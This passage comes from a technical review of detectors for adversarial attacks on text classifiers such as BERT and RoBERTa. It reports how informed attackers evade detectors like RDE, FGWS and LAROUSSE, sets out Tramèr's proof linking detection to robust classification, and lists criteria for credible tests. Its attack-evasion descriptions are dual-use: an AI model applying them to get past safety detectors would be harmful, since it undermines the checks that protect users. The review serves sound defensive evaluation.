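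The detection rate fell by 22 points between leads of 10 and 20, even though the model's confidence hardly changed. With ten classes, a lead of 10 already means a confidence above 99.9%. LID seems to respond to how far an input lies beyond the decision boundary, even at distances where the softmax output is nearly constant. A study that matched attacked and clean texts on confidence alone could therefore leave a difference that affects LID, so matching on the logit gap would be safer.

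Distance from the boundary can't be the only influence on the detection rate. With a second attack, it was 43% at a lead of zero, rose to 60% at a lead of 10, and then fell.

LID also did badly on images made to fool one network and then shown to another. On CIFAR-10 this is weak evidence against LID, because most of the attacks failed, with the second network still classifying 69% to 96% of the images correctly. But on handwritten digits, the most confident attacks fooled the second network at least 94% of the time, and LID caught only 31% to 36% of them.

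The text studies of LID described earlier do not appear to have varied the attack's confidence in this way. They used attacks that mostly stop once the label flips, the kind LID detected best on images. Attackers can also cause confident mistakes without trying to, as happened with the inserted sentences in *Antares-Smaug*.

### RDE against an informed attacker

Yoo and colleagues tested their density detector, RDE, against a partly informed attacker. The attacker knows that RDE flags embeddings far from ordinary examples of the predicted class, so it pushes each review further into the wrong class. The table gives AUROC on long film reviews. RDE+ is RDE with a repaired victim model.

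| Attack and victim model | RDE, static | RDE, informed | RDE+, informed | Perplexity, static | Perplexity, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 0.977 | 0.947 | 0.956 | 0.769 | 0.790 |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 0.986 | 0.929 | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.844 |
| PWWS, BERT | 0.952 | 0.924 | 0.942 | 0.717 | 0.737 |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 0.972 | 0.920 | 0.945 | 0.761 | 0.817 |

RDE lost between 2.8 and 5.7 points of AUROC. The largest loss was for TextFooler on RoBERTa, where the chance that a random clean review looks more suspicious than a random attack rose fivefold, from 1.4% to 7.1%. Detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate would show the practical effect better, but Yoo and colleagues report only AUROC for this test.

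RDE+ briefly retrains the victim model to be as uncertain as possible about 80 static attacks that the detector has already caught. This moves similar texts towards the decision boundary and away from both classes. RoBERTa's accuracy on clean text did not fall. RDE+ recovered between a quarter and two-thirds of the lost AUROC, but RDE then needs adversarial examples. Retraining also changes the defence, so by the standard that Athalye and colleagues set, the attacker should then have the chance to respond to the retrained model.

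Yoo and colleagues accept that an attacker with access to all the parameters can easily evade RDE. They approximated this attacker by continuing each attack until the model had completely misclassified the review. The resulting texts got past RDE but contained more grammatical errors, had higher perplexity and were less similar in meaning to the originals. They argue that human readers, or a detector that doesn't rely on the victim model's embeddings, would detect these texts.

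That argument rests on automatic measures of text quality rather than human judgements, but it fits the table, where perplexity became better at detecting the informed attacker's text and RDE became worse. A defender could use both scores, but this attacker was avoiding only RDE. An attacker who knew about both would also try to keep perplexity low, and the experiment doesn't show how much harder that would be.

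### FGWS and RS&V under attack

Wang and colleagues gave attackers access to the detector. They tested FGWS, which replaces rare words, and their own RS&V, which replaces random words and takes a vote. Both methods also correct the label of a flagged text, so the table gives the classifier's accuracy after correction, in per cent. The classifier was a small neural network that labels news items.

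| Attack | No defence | FGWS, static | FGWS, attacked | RS&V, static | RS&V, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 43.6 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| PWWS | 37.1 | 75.8 | 45.4 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| Particle swarm | 36.4 | 76.2 | 42.7 | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| TextFooler | 24.8 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| HLA | 41.9 | 80.0 | 50.9 | 88.1 | 89.4 |

FGWS lost about 30 points on average. Against four of the five attacks, it improved the classifier by less than ten points compared with no defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that attackers avoided rare words. If so, limiting attackers to common words hurts them less than Mozes and colleagues' preliminary tests had indicated.

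RS&V's average loss of only about one point doesn't establish that it is robust. Under HLA, accuracy was higher when the attacker could also attack the detector. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so a competent one should never do worse for having it. Athalye and colleagues list a similar result, in which attackers with less access do better, as one sign that a defence has made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

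Randomness is the likely reason. RS&V may give different answers to the same text, and Wang and colleagues say this uncertainty makes good attacks harder to find. Two image defences also relied on randomness, and their accuracy fell to 0% when Athalye and colleagues tested them with the random draws taken into account. RS&V might hold up better, because voting over 25 versions makes its output fairly stable. The published test covers only one small model and one dataset, so it can't show whether RS&V would.

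### Does it help if a score has no gradient?

Colombo and colleagues say that their detector, LAROUSSE, offers security guarantees against gradient-based attacks because its depth score is non-differentiable. The score depends only on which side of each random cut an embedding falls. A tiny change to the embedding usually crosses no cut and leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack.

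Many text attacks don't need that direction. TextFooler and PWWS query the model, and could query a depth score as easily as a probability. The attacks in Colombo and colleagues' own benchmark used about 800 model queries on average. Queries to the depth score would still be informative, because the score should behave almost like a smooth function over the distance that a word swap moves an embedding. It averages 10,000 cuts, so crossing one cut changes it by at most 0.0001.

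Results on images are discouraging too. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven depended on missing or misleading gradients. They defeated six of these completely and the other partly. The LID detector was one of the seven, and it failed against attackers who never used its gradient.

A guarantee would need a proof that no permitted edit gets past the detector. The lack of a gradient rules out one way of searching for such an edit, but the edit may still exist. The STAKEOUT results don't prove otherwise, because they come from static attacks, which don't adapt to the detector.

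### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detection has a limited advantage over classification, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

Combine a classifier and a detector into one system that either labels a text or rejects it. Let $D$ be a measure of distance between texts, and take a clean text $x$ with true label $y$. The system is robust on $x$ up to distance $d$ if it meets two conditions:

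- It accepts $x$ and labels it $y$.
- It either rejects or labels as $y$ every text within distance $d$ of $x$.

The first condition excludes a system that rejects everything. From any such system, one can build a classifier that never rejects:

1. Given a text $\hat{x}$, run the system. If it accepts $\hat{x}$, return its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search for any text within $d/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the system accepts, and return that text's label. If there is none, guess.

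This classifier is correct on every $\hat{x}$ within $d/2$ of $x$. If the system accepts $\hat{x}$, the label must be $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is within $d$ of $x$. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is certain to find something, because $x$ itself is an accepted text within $d/2$. The search may come across a different accepted text $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality gives

$$D(x, x') \leq D(x, \hat{x}) + D(\hat{x}, x') \leq \tfrac{d}{2} + \tfrac{d}{2} = d,$$

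so the system must label $x'$ as $y$ too. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The obstacle is the search in the second step, which is usually intractable for images. For text, the difficulty depends on length. Suppose every word has five permitted substitutes and the system is robust to four swaps, so the classifier searches up to two swaps away. A 16-word review has 3,081 versions within that range. Checking them all would take about 11 seconds at the speed BERT classified news items in Zhu and colleagues' tests. If the review has 161 words and the system is robust to ten swaps, the classifier must check about 2.7 trillion versions, which would take roughly 300 years. A robust detector for short texts would therefore come close to providing a usable robust classifier.

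Word swaps must also be reversible for the proof to work. The search starts from the attacked text and must be able to return to $x$, so if "perfect" may become "spotless", then "spotless" must be allowed to become "perfect". Synonym lists often break this rule, because one word can be among another's closest neighbours without the reverse being true. Chains of swaps could also take the search to a text that the detector's guarantee doesn't cover, for example if "spotless" may become "stainless" but "perfect" may not. Sorting words into fixed groups, in which any word may replace any other, solves both problems. Defining distance as the smallest number of reversible swaps between two texts also solves them, provided that the guarantee covers chains of swaps.

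### Using the proof to check a claim

Tramèr uses the result to judge whether published detection rates are believable. If a detector's rates held against every attack, the share of inputs on which the system is robust would be at least

$$1 - \text{false-alarm rate} - \text{missed attacks} - \text{classifier's error on clean inputs}.$$

He worked this out for 14 image detectors and compared each with the best known classifier at half the distance. Twelve implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Ma and colleagues' LID results on handwritten digits implied robust accuracy of at least 99%, when the best classifier reached 72%. The 2018 Mahalanobis detector implied at least 81% on CIFAR-10, compared with 59%. Either these simple statistical tests had greatly advanced robust classification without aiming to, or their detection rates did not hold against every attack. Most of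 the researchers had tested only fixed attacks.

The same calculation works for text. On long film reviews, RDE missed 3.4% of TextFooler's attacks on BERT at a 10% false-alarm rate, and BERT mislabeled 8.1% of clean reviews. If RDE did as well against every attack with the same limit on swaps, one could build a classifier that was right on at least 78.5% of reviews under any attack limited to half as many swaps. Yoo and colleagues don't claim that RDE does this well against every attack, and their own test with a fully informed attacker shows that it doesn't.

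Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to $d/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust up to $d$, by rejecting any text within $d/2$ of another that the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects clean texts on which the classifier isn't robust. Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr cites was robust on 39% of images, and a certified detector was robust on 37% at twice the distance.

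Detection could offer a guarantee if the defender used a certified defence against word swaps and rejected every text whose label it could not certify. The guarantee would apply only to the swaps on the defender's list, and false alarms might be frequent.

### What detection is still good for

A detector without a guarantee can still be worth running, because many attackers will never adapt to it. If an attacker uses a ready-made TextAttack recipe, the published detection rates are a reasonable guide to how often a detector will catch the altered texts, at least when they are similar to the texts used in testing.

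Adapting to a detector makes an attack harder. When TextFooler had to push reviews further into the wrong class, its average number of queries per review on RoBERTa rose 26%, from 625 to 786. The damage to the text is probably a bigger problem for the attacker, since a spammer needs readers to understand the message. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect outside text in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. Their detector either caught more than 80% of attacks or forced the attacker to make changes more than 150% larger.

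Flags can also limit how many queries an attacker makes. If an attack needs 800 queries and the detector flags 5% of the trial texts, the attack raises about 40 flags. A service could suspend an account after ten flags, but this works only if the false-alarm rate is low. At a 10% rate, an honest user would reach ten flags after about 100 texts, while at 0.1% the same user would reach them after about 10,000.

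An attacker can avoid these limits by testing attacks on a private copy of the model, but Liu and colleagues found that many word swaps that fool one copy of BERT fail against a retrained one.

### Recent detectors tested against informed attackers

Two recent studies, both on images, focus on testing detectors against attackers who know about them. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, observe that researchers still test most detectors on attackers who don't. Their method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains the detector on images optimized to fool both. They report significantly better detection against a fully informed attacker on three datasets with six detector designs. The detector may, however, learn to resist only the kinds of attack used to train it.

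*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) combines two signals that resemble geometry and confidence shift. One measures whether the network's layers are consistent with one another, and the other how much the prediction changes under small transformations of the image. Against one strong static attack on CIFAR-10, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.9999. The next table shows how it did in harder tests and in one with limited queries, at a 5% false-alarm rate and with no pixel changing by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. Robust accuracy here is the share of correctly classified images for which the attacker did not manage to both fool the classifier and evade the detector.

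| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fully informed attacker, targeting the combined score | 21–23% |
| Fully informed attacker, a different method | 34% |
| Fully informed attacker, classifier trained to resist attacks | 93–94% |
| 1,000 queries to the classifier, ignoring the detector | 98% |

The detector therefore failed on more than three-quarters of images despite an almost perfect static score. The last row shows that without the detector, robust accuracy under the same queries was 5.5%. That attacker was static, so the result supports using a detector against unsophisticated attackers but provides little evidence about adaptive ones.

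The 93% figure may pass Tramèr's check, although it looks suspiciously high. If the robustly trained classifier correctly classified 90% of clean images, the system was robust on at least $0.90 \times 0.933 - 0.05$, or about 79%, of all images. That equals the best robust accuracy Tramèr cites for a classifier at half the distance. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on their detector have yet to be tried.

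### What a credible test includes

The failures above suggest what to look for in a claim that a text detector resists informed attackers:

- The researchers state what the attacker knows, which edits are allowed and how many. They fix the detector before designing the attack, and repeat the attack if they change the detector.
- An attack counts as a success only if it fools the victim model, evades the detector and preserves the meaning. People should check the meaning, at least on a sample.
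- The researchers try several attacks, including some that need no gradients, and count a text as defeated if any of them succeeds. If two attacks each defeat a different 30% of texts, the detector has failed on 60%.
- Giving the attacker more knowledge or more edits never lowers the success rate. With no limit on edits, the attack should almost always succeed. If it doesn't, the attack is at fault.
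- For a randomized detector, the test covers many random draws.
- The researchers set the threshold on separate clean texts, report low false-alarm rates and count rejected clean texts as errors.
- They report what evasion cost the attacker in queries, edits and readability.
- They work out what robust classifier the result would imply, and explain why that is believable.
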